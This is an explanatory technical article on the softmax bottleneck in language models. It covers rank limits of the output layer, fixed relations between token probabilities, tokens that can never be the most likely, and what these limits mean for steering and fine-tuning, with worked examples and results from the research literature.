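# The softmax bottleneck and the limits it sets on controlling language model behavior

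## How a language model turns a hidden state into next-token probabilities

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. At each step it condenses what it has computed about the text so far into a hidden state, a list of usually a few thousand numbers. The output layer, its last layer, turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in a vocabulary that often has more than a hundred thousand. The hidden state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, and the resulting limit on the model's predictions is called the softmax bottleneck. This limit matters to anyone who wants to change a model's behavior, for instance to make it refuse certain requests or stop flattering its users. They need to know whether the output layer can express the new behavior and, if it can, whether adding one fixed vector to the hidden state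 is enough or the change has to happen deeper in the network or in the output layer itself.

### From text to hidden state

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually split into several. A model's vocabulary is the full list of its tokens, which developers fix before training, and V is the number of tokens in that list. OpenAI built the vocabulary for its open-weight gpt-oss models (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025) with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring pieces into a new token. That vocabulary also includes some tokens that do not stand for ordinary text, such as those that mark the boundaries between messages.

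The first layer of the network looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in the text. Each layer above it then revises these vectors, carrying information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The larger OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, has 36 such layers, and its vectors are 2,880 numbers long throughout. That length is the hidden width, d. A vector at any stage is a hidden state, and the final hidden state, h, is the one the output layer uses to predict the next token. The backbone is everything in the network below the output layer.

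Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most transformers have a normalization step that rescales the hidden state just before the output layer. Here h means the vector after that step. The rescaling restricts which vectors can occur, but a limit that holds for every possible vector also holds for the ones a real model produces.

### From hidden state to probabilities

The output layer is the unembedding matrix W, a table of numbers with V rows and d columns. Each token v has its own row, the vector w_v. To score a token, the network multiplies the entries of w_v and h pairwise and adds the products. The result, written w_v · h, is the token's logit. It is large when the two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones.

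Logits can be any numbers, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function makes them positive by exponentiating them and then divides by the total:

p(v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Researchers have tried many designs for the backbone, but Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, note that all of them end in this same arrangement of one linear map and a softmax. On this view a language model is a very large machine for extracting features, with an ordinary classifier on top whose classes are the tokens.

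A model small enough to work through by hand has d = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Token | Vector w_v | Logit for h = (1, 0.5) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (2, 0) | 2 | 62.6% |
| coffee | (0, 2) | 1 | 23.0% |
| water | (−2, −2) | −3 | 0.4% |
| juice | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 14.0% |

Adding 10 to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential and their total grow by the same factor, exp(10), which cancels in the division. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Tea is exp(2 − 1), or about 2.7, times as likely as coffee, and the ratio would be the same if their logits were 102 and 101. An intervention that raises every token's logit by the same amount therefore has no effect on the probabilities.

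Subtracting one vector a from every row of W also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it lowers every logit by the same amount, a · h. The probabilities therefore depend on the positions of the tokens' vectors (the rows of W) relative to one another, not on their absolute positions. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom when storing the output layers of small models with four bits per entry instead of sixteen, which requires rounding the entries and so distorts the predictions. Shifting all the rows before rounding changes the rounding errors without changing the unrounded model's predictions. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the simplest rounding method gave a divergence of 1.23 from the original predictions (zero would mean identical ones), and a well-chosen shift cut it to 0.35.

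Some models' output layers are not purely linear. Google's Gemma 4, for example, passes its logits through a squashing function that keeps them between −30 and 30. Adding a constant to every logit before squashing does change the probabilities, so Kadav and colleagues had to restore the constant before that step to keep the predictions intact.

### Rank, span and convex hull

The four-token model also serves to explain three terms from linear algebra. Each possible list of logits has four entries, but h has only two numbers with which to set them. Written out, the list is

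h₁ × (2, 0, −2, 0.5) + h₂ × (0, 2, −2, 0)

where the two lists in brackets are the columns of W. The span of some vectors is the set of everything one can build from them by scaling and adding. The span of these two columns is a flat plane inside the four-dimensional space of logit lists, and the model cannot leave it. The list (2, 1, −3, 0.5) lies on the plane. The list (2, 1, −3, 5) does not, and adding a constant to all its entries does not bring it back.

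The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions in that span. It is also the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. Here the vector for water is −tea − coffee and the vector for juice is a quarter of tea, so the rows for tea and coffee are enough to rebuild all four, and the rank is 2. Once h has fixed the logits of tea and coffee, those of water and juice follow. In general, the rank of W cannot exceed d, however many rows W has, which is why the output layer cannot represent every distribution over the vocabulary (Godey and Artzi, *Copy-Paste Language Models*, 2026).

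A convex hull is more restrictive than a span because it contains only weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For points on paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The vectors for tea, coffee and water form a triangle, and juice lies inside it, because (0.5, 0) is half of tea plus a quarter each of coffee and water. The logit for juice is therefore the same weighted average of the other three logits for every h. In the example, it is half of 2 plus a quarter of 1 plus a quarter of −3, which is 0.5.

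### The dimensions of current models

Real output layers have the same structure at a much larger scale. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence lists exact dimensions for its six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). DeepSeek gives its models' exact widths in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) but rounds the vocabulary size to 128K. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* rounds the vocabulary size to 160K, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* quote the exact number from the configuration file. Kadav and colleagues' survey of output layers gives the dimensions of Qwen3.5 4B, a small model from Alibaba, based on its official configuration.

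| Model | Year | Hidden width d | Vocabulary V | V divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 2,880 | 201,088 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2026 | 2,560 | 248,320 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 7,168 | 128K (rounded) | about 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 7,168 | 163,840 | 23 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 2026 | 6,144 | 250,624 | 41 |

The vocabulary sizes are the numbers of rows in W, some of which may be padding or reserved slots that stand for no text. For gpt-oss, *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 tokens, while OpenAI lists 201,088. This half-percent difference does not affect the comparison with d.

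Vocabularies have grown quickly. Meta's Llama 2 had 32,000 tokens in 2023 and its Llama 4 had 202,048 two years later, according to the configurations that Kadav and colleagues collected. A larger vocabulary generally encodes the same text in fewer tokens, so the model generates it in fewer steps. It also adds rows to the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, but Park and colleagues say these rows add almost nothing to the size of a model with more than 100 billion parameters. In both sizes of gpt-oss, for example, the tables hold 1.16 billion parameters, which is about 1% of the larger model and 5.5% of the smaller.

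Increasing the width takes more compute, since every layer of the backbone has to work at that width, and developers of the largest models have mostly put their added parameters elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3 had a width of 7,168 in 2024, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, have the same width. Small models have the highest ratio of vocabulary size to width, because they often share a vocabulary with much larger models in the same family. The 3.7-billion-parameter model in the *K2-Horizon* family has a width of 2,560 and the same 250,624-token vocabulary as the flagship, or about 98 tokens for each coordinate of h.

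### Behavior as a distribution over responses

To write a response, the system picks a token from the next-token distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until it picks a token that marks the end. Most uses need hundreds or thousands of steps, but occasionally one is enough. For example, lecture slides from Stanford (2025) treat sentiment classification as next-word prediction by giving the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and checking which next word it assigns the highest probability.

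Because the tokens come one at a time, the probability of a whole response y₁, y₂, …, y_T to a prompt x is a product:

P(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so a response whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.27. A behavior is a set of distributions over responses, one for each prompt of interest. "The model refuses this request nine times in ten" means that the probabilities of the responses that are refusals add up to 0.9. Changing the behavior means moving probability from some responses to others.

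The network produces a distribution over whole responses only as a product of next-token distributions, each computed from a new hidden state h and the same W. Changing the model's behavior therefore requires changing next-token distributions, and usually many different sets of changes would work. For example, a higher refusal rate might come from a different opening word or from a shift to refusing three sentences into the response.

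A model's behavior also depends on the rule for picking tokens. For single-step tasks without tools, Moonshot AI evaluated Kimi K3 at a temperature of 1.0 and a "top-p" of 0.95. The system divides all logits by the temperature before the softmax, so a value of 1.0 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 2 has the same effect as dividing h by 2, so W already allows this change. Top-p, however, can give tokens a probability of exactly zero, which the softmax alone never does. At a setting of 0.95, the system keeps the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and sets the rest to zero.

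### Where one can intervene

A developer can change the next-token distributions for a given prompt in five places. Editing the logits or W changes what the output layer can express. Editing hidden states or the backbone changes only which h reaches W, so any limits W imposes still apply. The numbers below are for gpt-oss-120b.

- The logits: 201,088 scores at each step, any of which one can raise, lower or overwrite before the softmax. Software that bans a word does this, by setting the logits of its tokens to minus infinity.
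- The unembedding matrix W, with about 579 million entries. A new vector for one token changes that token's logit in every context. In models with tied embeddings the same matrix also supplies the vectors with which the network reads its input, so an edit to W changes how the model reads the token as well. The *K2-Horizon* models keep the two matrices separate, while Phi-4-mini ties them.
- The final hidden state h: 2,880 numbers at each step. A change here goes straight through W, with no further layer to modify it.
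- Hidden states at earlier layers, with 2,880 numbers for each layer and each position in the text. The remaining layers process the change before it reaches the output, so one and the same edit can shift h differently in different contexts. A steering vector is a fixed vector that one adds to the hidden states, at one of these layers or at the last.
- The backbone's weights, nearly 116 billion numbers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, usually changes many of them at once, and often W along with them. Unlike a fixed vector, new weights can compute a different correction to h for every text.

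## Why most probability distributions are out of reach: the softmax bottleneck

A language model computes a new hidden state for each context (the text before the token to predict) but always scores the tokens with the same unembedding matrix W. Yang, Dai and colleagues showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) that if the hidden state has too few dimensions for the language, sharing W forces the model to get some next-token distributions wrong, however good its backbone is. Their proof is short and uses many contexts at once.

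### The rank theorem

The final hidden states for N contexts form the rows of an N × d matrix H. The product HWᵀ is a table of logits, with one row per context and one column per token. Each row is a linear combination of the d columns of W, with the entries of that context's hidden state h as coefficients. The table's rank is therefore at most d, whatever hidden states the backbone produces.

Going from logits to probabilities takes one more step. The logarithm of the softmax is

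log p(v) = w_v · h − log Z, where Z = Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

Z depends on the context but not on the token v, so this step subtracts the same number from every entry in a row. Each row is then a linear combination of the d columns of W and a list of ones, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1.

Let A be the corresponding table for the language itself, containing the true log-probability of every token in every context. (Yang and colleagues assume that no true probability is zero, because zero has no logarithm.) If the rank of A is greater than d + 1, the model's table cannot equal A, so the model has the wrong distribution in at least one context. The proof does not depend on the backbone, so the result holds for a network of any size with any amount of training. It also holds for a language with infinitely many contexts if the table for some finite set of them has rank greater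 than d + 1.

Adding a constant to a row of logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model's logits only have to match A up to one constant per row. Yang and colleagues proved that, if the backbone can compute any function of the context, a perfect fit exists exactly when some choice of constants brings the rank of A down to d or less. Subtracting each row's mean always gives the lowest possible rank. A rank of d + 1 for A itself is not always low enough, although Godey and Artzi treat it as sufficient in their restatement of the theorem. For example, suppose that d = 1 and that a language with three tokens has two contexts, with the distributions (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). A has rank 2, which is d + 1, both before and after subtracting the row means, so no model with d = 1 can match both distributions.

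Either distribution would be easy to match alone, because setting each token's vector to log p(v) and h to 1 reproduces any distribution without zeros, even with d = 1. But the model must use the same vectors to produce other distributions in other contexts. Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019) write in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* that, for any given W, "almost all" distributions are impossible for the model to match exactly. Mathematically, this means that a distribution picked at random has zero probability of being reachable, just as a random point in a room has zero probability of lying on a particular sheet of infinitely thin paper.

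### Fixed relations between token probabilities

The rank theorem guarantees an error somewhere, but one can also write down which distributions a given W rules out. Choose a number c_v for each token so that the numbers add up to zero and the weighted sum of the token vectors, Σ c_v w_v, is zero too (in matrix form, Wᵀc = 0). Then multiply each log-probability by its c_v and add up:

Σ_v c_v log p(v) = (Σ_v c_v w_v) · h − (Σ_v c_v) log Z = 0

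Both brackets on the right are zero, so h and Z drop out, and the relation holds in every context.

The vector c has V unknowns and must satisfy d + 1 equations, so there are at least V − d − 1 independent relations. For gpt-oss-120b, this minimum is 201,088 − 2,880 − 1 = 198,207. A distribution over its vocabulary has 201,087 degrees of freedom, because the last probability follows from the others, but the hidden state provides only 2,880.

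The four-token model of tea, coffee, water and juice has d = 2, so it has one relation. It comes from juice, whose logit is a fixed weighted average of the other three:

p(juice) = p(tea)^½ × p(coffee)^¼ × p(water)^¼

No text can make this model give tea, coffee and water a probability of one third each, because juice would then also have to get one third, and the total would be four thirds.

Any d + 2 tokens satisfy at least one relation, because there are then more unknowns than equations. For gpt-oss-120b that means any 2,882 tokens. Smaller groups satisfy one only if their vectors happen to line up, and the simplest case with an obvious meaning is a parallelogram. If w_queen − w_king = w_woman − w_man, then in every context

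p(queen) / p(king) = p(woman) / p(man)

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, give the example of a jester who, after debating whether to bow first to the woman or the king, decides on one of them. The next word should be "woman" or "king". But if the output vectors for king, queen, man and woman form a parallelogram, with king − man = queen − woman, then p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man). If king and woman had 45% each, their product would be 0.2025, while queen and man, sharing the remaining 10%, could reach a product of at most 0.0025. King and woman cannot be the two most likely words, since their product would then exceed that of queen and man. A wider hidden state does not help as long as the four vectors form a parallelogram.

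Training tends to produce the parallelogram because a context that favors "queen" over "king" usually favors "woman" over "man" to a similar degree. The relation is therefore roughly right for most text, but it fails in unusual contexts like the jester's. The parallelogram is only approximate in trained models. If w_king + w_woman differs from w_queen + w_man by a small vector ε, the two products differ by a factor of exp(ε · h). Chang and McCallum consider a case where ε is shorter than 0.01 and h is no longer than 20. The factor is then at most exp(0.2), or about 1.22, which is far too small to make up for the failure in the jester's context. A larger mismatch would loosen the relation considerably.

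No change to h can break these relations. If the parallelogram is exact, a steering vector or further training of the backbone that multiplies the probability ratio of "queen" to "king" by ten also multiplies the ratio of "woman" to "man" by ten in the same context. Changing one ratio without the other requires changing W or editing the logits directly.

### An example with three tokens

A model with d = 1 is small enough to show every distribution it can produce. Let its tokens be "cold", "warm" and "hot", with the vectors −1, 0 and 1. The logits are then −h, 0 and h, and a single number moves all three probabilities:

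| h | cold | warm | hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |

The vector for "warm" is halfway between the vectors for "cold" and "hot", so p(warm) is always the geometric mean of the other two probabilities, the square root of p(cold) × p(hot). Suppose a text describes a shower that is nearly always either freezing or scalding, and the true probabilities are 0.45 for "cold", 0.10 for "warm" and 0.45 for "hot". The geometric mean of 0.45 and 0.45 is 0.45, not 0.10, so the model cannot produce this distribution. It can make "cold" and "hot" equally likely only by setting h to zero, which makes all three words equally likely.

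To find the best the model can do, one needs a measure of error. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(v) over the tokens that actually come next. If p* is the true distribution, the cross-entropy is

−Σ_v p*(v) log p(v) = log Z − h · Σ_v p*(v) w_v

This formula depends on the true distribution only through its average token vector, Σ p*(v) w_v. For the shower, the average is 0.45 × (−1) + 0.10 × 0 + 0.45 × 1, which is zero. The last term vanishes, so the best h is the one that minimizes log Z, h = 0, and the best fit is the uniform distribution. Its cross-entropy is log 3, or 1.099 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A perfect model would reach 0.949, the entropy of the true distribution, so the narrow output layer adds about 0.15 nats to the cross-entropy each time such a context comes up.

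The same calculation works for any d. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

Σ_v p(v) w_v = Σ_v p*(v) w_v

so the best fit has the same average token vector as the truth. Ganea and colleagues proved that, among all distributions with this average, the best fit is the one with the highest entropy, that is, the most evenly spread one. In other words, the model gets d averages right and is as noncommittal as possible about everything else. In the three-token model, every distribution of the form (x, 1 − 2x, x) has an average of zero and leads to the same uniform fit. A text after which "warm" is right 90% of the time, with 5% for each of the others, gets the same prediction as the text about the shower, and there the cost is 0.70 nats.

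A second coordinate solves the problem. With the vectors (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the hidden state (0, −1.5) gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, and every other distribution without zeros is also reachable. In general, reaching all such distributions over V tokens takes V − 1 coordinates. Below that number, each independent column added to W adds one more average that the fit must match, so the lowest achievable cross-entropy falls or stays the same.

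### The exponential as the cause

In *Sigsoftmax*, Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) asked which property of the softmax causes the limit. They studied the set of all lists of log-probabilities that the output layer can produce, rather than a table of contexts. The softmax exponentiates the logits, and taking the logarithm undoes this, leaving the logits minus a constant. The whole set therefore lies in the space spanned by the columns of W and the list of ones, which has at most d + 1 dimensions.

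If the softmax used a function other than the exponential, the logarithm would no longer cancel that function, and the set could bend out of that space. Kanai and colleagues multiplied the exponential by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. On the test set of the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text that was then a standard benchmark, the resulting table of log-probabilities had a rank of 4,640, compared with 402 for the ordinary softmax.

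A higher rank still does not make every distribution reachable. The reachable set extends through more dimensions, but the model has only d numbers it can vary to move within the set. Similarly, a bead on a wire bent through three dimensions can only slide back and forth. The squashing function that Gemma 4 applies to its logits has a similar effect. It is nonlinear, so the rank limit no longer applies exactly, but the model still has at most d degrees of freedom.

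The rank of 402 is two more than the 400 coordinates of the hidden state in that experiment. One of the extra dimensions comes from subtracting log Z. The other comes from an output bias, a fixed number b_v that some models add to the logit of each token. BERT, an early transformer from Google, has one, and GPT-2 does not. A bias amounts to an extra column of W that the model always multiplies by 1, so it raises both rank limits by one. It does not add a degree of freedom, since its contribution is the same in every context. The relations between probabilities remain, with a different constant in place of zero:

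Σ_v c_v log p(v) = Σ_v c_v b_v

In the three-token model, a bias of −1.5 on "warm" makes (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) reachable, at h = 0, but the model can no longer produce the uniform distribution.

Complete outputs reveal the dimension of the set they lie in, and therefore d, even if the developer keeps it secret. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used this to estimate a width d of about 4,096 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered the widths of five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed them.

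### Does natural language have a high rank?

The theorem has consequences only if the table A for real language has a rank above d + 1. Nobody can compute that rank, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that it is high, possibly as high as the vocabulary size, and gave two informal arguments. One is that the next word depends on the context in many subtle ways. For example, "Korea" is likely after "north" in an article on international politics but unlikely in a textbook on American domestic history. The other is that if the rank were low, a few hundred basic patterns could generate all next-word distributions, and they knew of no such patterns in linguistics or cognitive science. Neither argument gives an estimate of the rank, and the second is somewhat weaker now that hidden widths have grown from hundreds to thousands, because a few thousand basic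 patterns are more plausible than a few hundred. These patterns also need not correspond to anything linguists have named.

They experimented on recurrent networks, the dominant kind of language model before transformers. They replaced the softmax with a mixture of softmaxes, a weighted average of several softmax distributions, which does not have the rank limit. On the Penn Treebank, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the ordinary model had rank 400 and a mixture of 15 softmaxes had rank 9,981. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, fell from 58.95 to 55.97 (lower is better). On a much larger dataset with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, it fell from 42.77 to 37.10.

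They also ran a control with models that predict single characters. Such a model has a vocabulary of a few dozen, well below its hidden width, so it has no bottleneck. If mixtures helped only by removing the bottleneck, they should make no difference here. Models with and without a mixture both scored 1.49 bits per character on the test set.

Varying the number of softmaxes in the mixture gave a less clear picture:

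| Softmaxes in the mixture | Rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

Mixtures of softmaxes seem to help for some reason besides rank, though Yang and colleagues read these results as a clear positive correlation between rank and performance. The mixture of three had 16 times the rank of the ordinary model but hardly better perplexity (58.62 against 58.95), although this comparison is rough because the ordinary model had different settings. Going from 5 softmaxes to 15 raised the rank by only 12% but improved perplexity by 1.4 points.

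Later work supports this reading. Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021), in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, built a family of output functions that produce many different ranks and compared the models' perplexities. Perplexity correlated fairly weakly with rank, and a high rank was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better perplexity. The success of mixtures is therefore not good evidence that language has a high rank.

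A more direct test is to fit a low-rank table to real next-token frequencies. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took about 84,000 contexts from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and counted which tokens followed each one. He then fitted a table of logits to these frequencies. The table had rank 2,560, the hidden width of the 2.8-billion-parameter model in Pythia, a family of open research models trained on the Pile. He chose the best-fitting hidden state for each context directly, without using a backbone to compute it. The table matched the frequencies far more closely than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest, with 12 billion parameters. On these contexts, then, the output layer could have expressed much better predictions than the models made, so most of their error must have another source.

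Izzo concludes that the high-rank hypothesis does not hold, at least for this sample, and leaves open whether more contexts would change the result. The sample has far fewer contexts than the roughly 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes in training, although those contexts occur about 254 billion times in total. Half of them have an entropy below 0.24 nats, which means that one continuation usually dominates. Low-rank logits may do worse on a sample with more contexts like the jester's, where several unrelated words are plausible.

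### Exact equality and the size of the errors

Izzo's result is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem concerns exact equality and his test measured closeness. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to a low-rank table almost always gives it full rank, so A could have the highest possible rank and still be almost indistinguishable from a table that a model can produce. In the three-token model, (0.34, 0.32, 0.34) and (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) are both unreachable, and the uniform distribution is the best fit to each, but the KL divergence is only 0.0004 nats for the first, compared with 0.15 for the second.

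Ganea and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the error. The singular values of a table measure how much of it lies along each successive dimension, and those of A beyond the first d + 1 set a minimum for the total squared error in the log-probabilities. The researchers point out that this measure has a serious drawback because it gives most weight to improbable tokens. Giving a one-in-a-billion token ten times its true probability counts as much as predicting 10% for a token whose true probability is 1%. The first mistake barely affects cross-entropy, which weights each token by its true probability.

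How much the bottleneck matters therefore depends on which tokens have the wrong probabilities. A relation among thousands of tokens may force their log-probabilities to shift by a certain amount, but if the shift falls on tokens that almost never occur, the model's text will hardly change. Godey and Artzi show that, in principle, a model with a hidden width of only 2 and suitable token vectors can give the most likely token in every context its correct probability to any desired precision, however large the vocabulary. The rank theorem is consistent with that outcome and also with one like the jester's, where the error falls on the most plausible words.

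## Tokens that can never be the most likely

In the four-token model of tea, coffee, water and juice, the vector for juice lies inside the triangle that the other three vectors form, so its logit is always a weighted average of theirs. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so juice can never be the single most likely token, whatever text comes before. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) described this effect in language models and named it stolen probability, because the token on the inside always loses probability to those on the outside.

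### The convex-hull argument

Suppose that w_v is a mix of other tokens' vectors, w_v = Σ α_u w_u, where the weights α_u are nonnegative and add up to one. Then for every hidden state h

w_v · h = Σ_u α_u (w_u · h) ≤ max_u (w_u · h)

If w_v is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, token v can at best tie with those tokens, which happens when they all have the same logit (at h = 0, for instance). If w_v lies outside the convex hull of the other vectors, it extends further than all of them in some direction, and moving h far enough in that direction brings p(v) arbitrarily close to 100%.

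In an example model with d = 2, four tokens have vectors at the corners of a square, and a fifth has a vector inside it. The corner tokens are "north" at (0, 2), "south" at (0, −2), "east" at (2, 0) and "west" at (−2, 0). The inside token is "inland" at (1, 0).

| h | north | south | east | west | inland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| (0.55, 0) | 14.1% | 14.1% | 42.5% | 4.7% | 24.5% |
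| (2, 0) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 85.3% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| (0, 2) | 94.8% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Moving h to the right raises the probability of "inland" at first, but it raises the logit of "east" twice as much as that of "inland", so beyond a certain point the probability of "inland" falls. The 24.5% in the second row is the highest probability "inland" can reach.

That maximum follows from the mixing weights. Write ℓ_u for the logit w_u · h, and H(α) = −Σ α_u log α_u for the entropy of the weights, which is larger the more evenly they are spread. Then

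Σ_{u≠v} exp(ℓ_u) ≥ Σ_u α_u exp(ℓ_u − log α_u) ≥ exp(Σ_u α_u (ℓ_u − log α_u)) = exp(ℓ_v + H(α))

The first step drops the tokens with zero weight. The second uses the fact that an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. Putting the result into the softmax gives

p(v) ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(H(α)))

A token whose vector is the average of k other tokens' vectors can never have a probability above 1/(k + 1). If its vector is identical to another token's, the limit is 1/2.

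Often several mixes give the same vector. "Inland" is three quarters "east" plus one quarter "west", which caps its probability at 36.3%. It is also 9/16 "east", 3/16 each "north" and "south", and 1/16 "west", which caps it at 24.5%. Every mix gives a valid cap, and the mix with the highest entropy gives the lowest. If a token is strictly inside the hull, some hidden state gives it a probability exactly equal to that lowest cap.

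### Evidence from small models

Demeter and colleagues looked for the effect in two kinds of recurrent network, one with an ordinary softmax (AWD-LSTM) and one with the mixture of softmaxes from Yang and colleagues. The cap also applies to a mixture, because a mixture averages several softmaxes over the same token vectors and the cap applies to each. Demeter and colleagues trained both kinds of network on Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, at widths of 50, 100 and 200.

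Computing a convex hull exactly was too slow above ten dimensions, so the study used an approximate method to classify words as interior or non-interior. It then recorded the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text and averaged these values over the top 500 words in each group. For comparison, it did the same with a random set of words and with a trigram model, which predicts a word from counts of three-word sequences and has no token vectors.

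| Model | Width | Words classed as interior | Interior | Random words | Trigram, interior words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 31.3% | 15.6% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 43.3% | 12.5% |
| Mixture | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 22.9% | 16.8% |
| Mixture | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 50.5% | 22.6% |
| Mixture | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 51.4% | 30.9% |

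The AWD-LSTM models almost never gave interior words a noticeable probability, although the trigram model shows that these words were likely in some contexts. In the mixture model of width 100, blending in trigram predictions where an interior word was likely to come next cut the test perplexity on those words from 645.6 to 306.7. Overall perplexity fell only from 67.4 to 67.0 because interior words are rare. However, the blend might help with any rare word, and the experiment had no control group of equally rare words outside the interior set.

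The counts of interior words are weaker evidence than they look. For each model, Demeter and colleagues set the method's tolerance to the lowest value that classed at least 1,000 words as interior, so the method would have found interior words in any model. They checked its precision only in ten or fewer dimensions. The last row of the table also fits poorly with the cap, because an average maximum of 40% would require hundreds of words whose vectors each nearly coincide with that of one other word. Many of those 2,009 words were therefore probably not interior.

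### An exact test on 150 models

In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) replaced the approximate method with an exact one. They call a token "unargmaxable" if no hidden state gives it the highest probability (the "argmax" is the option with the highest score).

Their test also covers output layers with a bias b_v for each token. A bias can change which token is the most likely, although Demeter and colleagues had argued that it cannot lift the bound because it only multiplies a word's probability by a constant. With biases, a token inside the hull can be the most likely if b_v is larger than the weighted average Σ α_u b_u for every mix that reproduces its vector. In the example, any positive bias on "inland" is enough if the other tokens have none. With a bias of 1, "inland" is the most likely token at h = (0.55,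 0), with a probability of 46.9%. It can be the most likely only within 1.41 of the origin, because further out the corner tokens' logits outgrow the bias.

To test token v, one looks for an h that satisfies

(w_u − w_v) · h + (b_u − b_v) < 0 for every other token u

Each inequality confines h to one side of a flat boundary, and linear programming either finds a point that satisfies all of them or proves that none exists. Grivas and colleagues used it to find the center of the largest ball that fits in the permitted region, so the ball's radius also indicates how much room the token has. They limited each coordinate of h to between −100 and 100, since real networks do not produce arbitrarily large values. In two models they ran on 10 million sentence pairs, every coordinate stayed within that range.

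The linear program is slow for large vocabularies, so a quick search runs first. For each token v, the search starts at h = w_v. If another token u scores highest there, the search reflects h across the boundary where u and v tie, and it repeats this up to 2,500 times. If v scores highest at any point, then v can be the most likely token. Only tokens for which the search finds no such h need the linear program.

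| Models | Hidden width | Models with unargmaxable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 language models (versions of BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa and GPT-2) | not listed | 0 |
| 32 Helsinki translation models | 512 | 13 |
| 4 Facebook translation models | 1,024 | 0 |
| 82 Edinburgh translation models | 500 or 512 | 0 |
| 25 Bergamot translation models | 256 to 1,024 | 0 |

The 13 models each had between 1 and 184 such tokens. Most were single characters, and the rest were mainly garbled fragments and the marker for unknown words. The only two recognizable word stems were "erecti", from rare or misspelled clinical terms, and most of the Russian word for "preliminary", capitalized and split in an unusual way. A model can still write those words with other tokens, so Grivas and colleagues expect no visible effect on translations.

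Some of these tokens could be the most likely if there were no limit on h. In the Arabic-to-English model, the exact test ruled out 184 tokens, but the quick search had failed on only 40. For the others, the search had apparently found hidden states that would make them the most likely, but all of those states were outside the allowed range.

### Why a wide hidden state makes the effect rare

A vector is inside the hull only if there is no direction in which it extends past the others, and each added dimension gives it more directions in which it could. A rough calculation with random vectors shows how many dimensions are usually enough. If h equals w_v, the logit of v is the squared length of w_v, which grows in proportion to d, while the largest logit among the other tokens grows only with the square root of d. Token v therefore usually wins once d exceeds about 2 log V, which is 18 for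 a vocabulary of 10,000 and 24 for one of 200,000. This agrees with simulations by Grivas and colleagues, who expect no unargmaxable tokens among 10,000 random vectors beyond a width of about 30.

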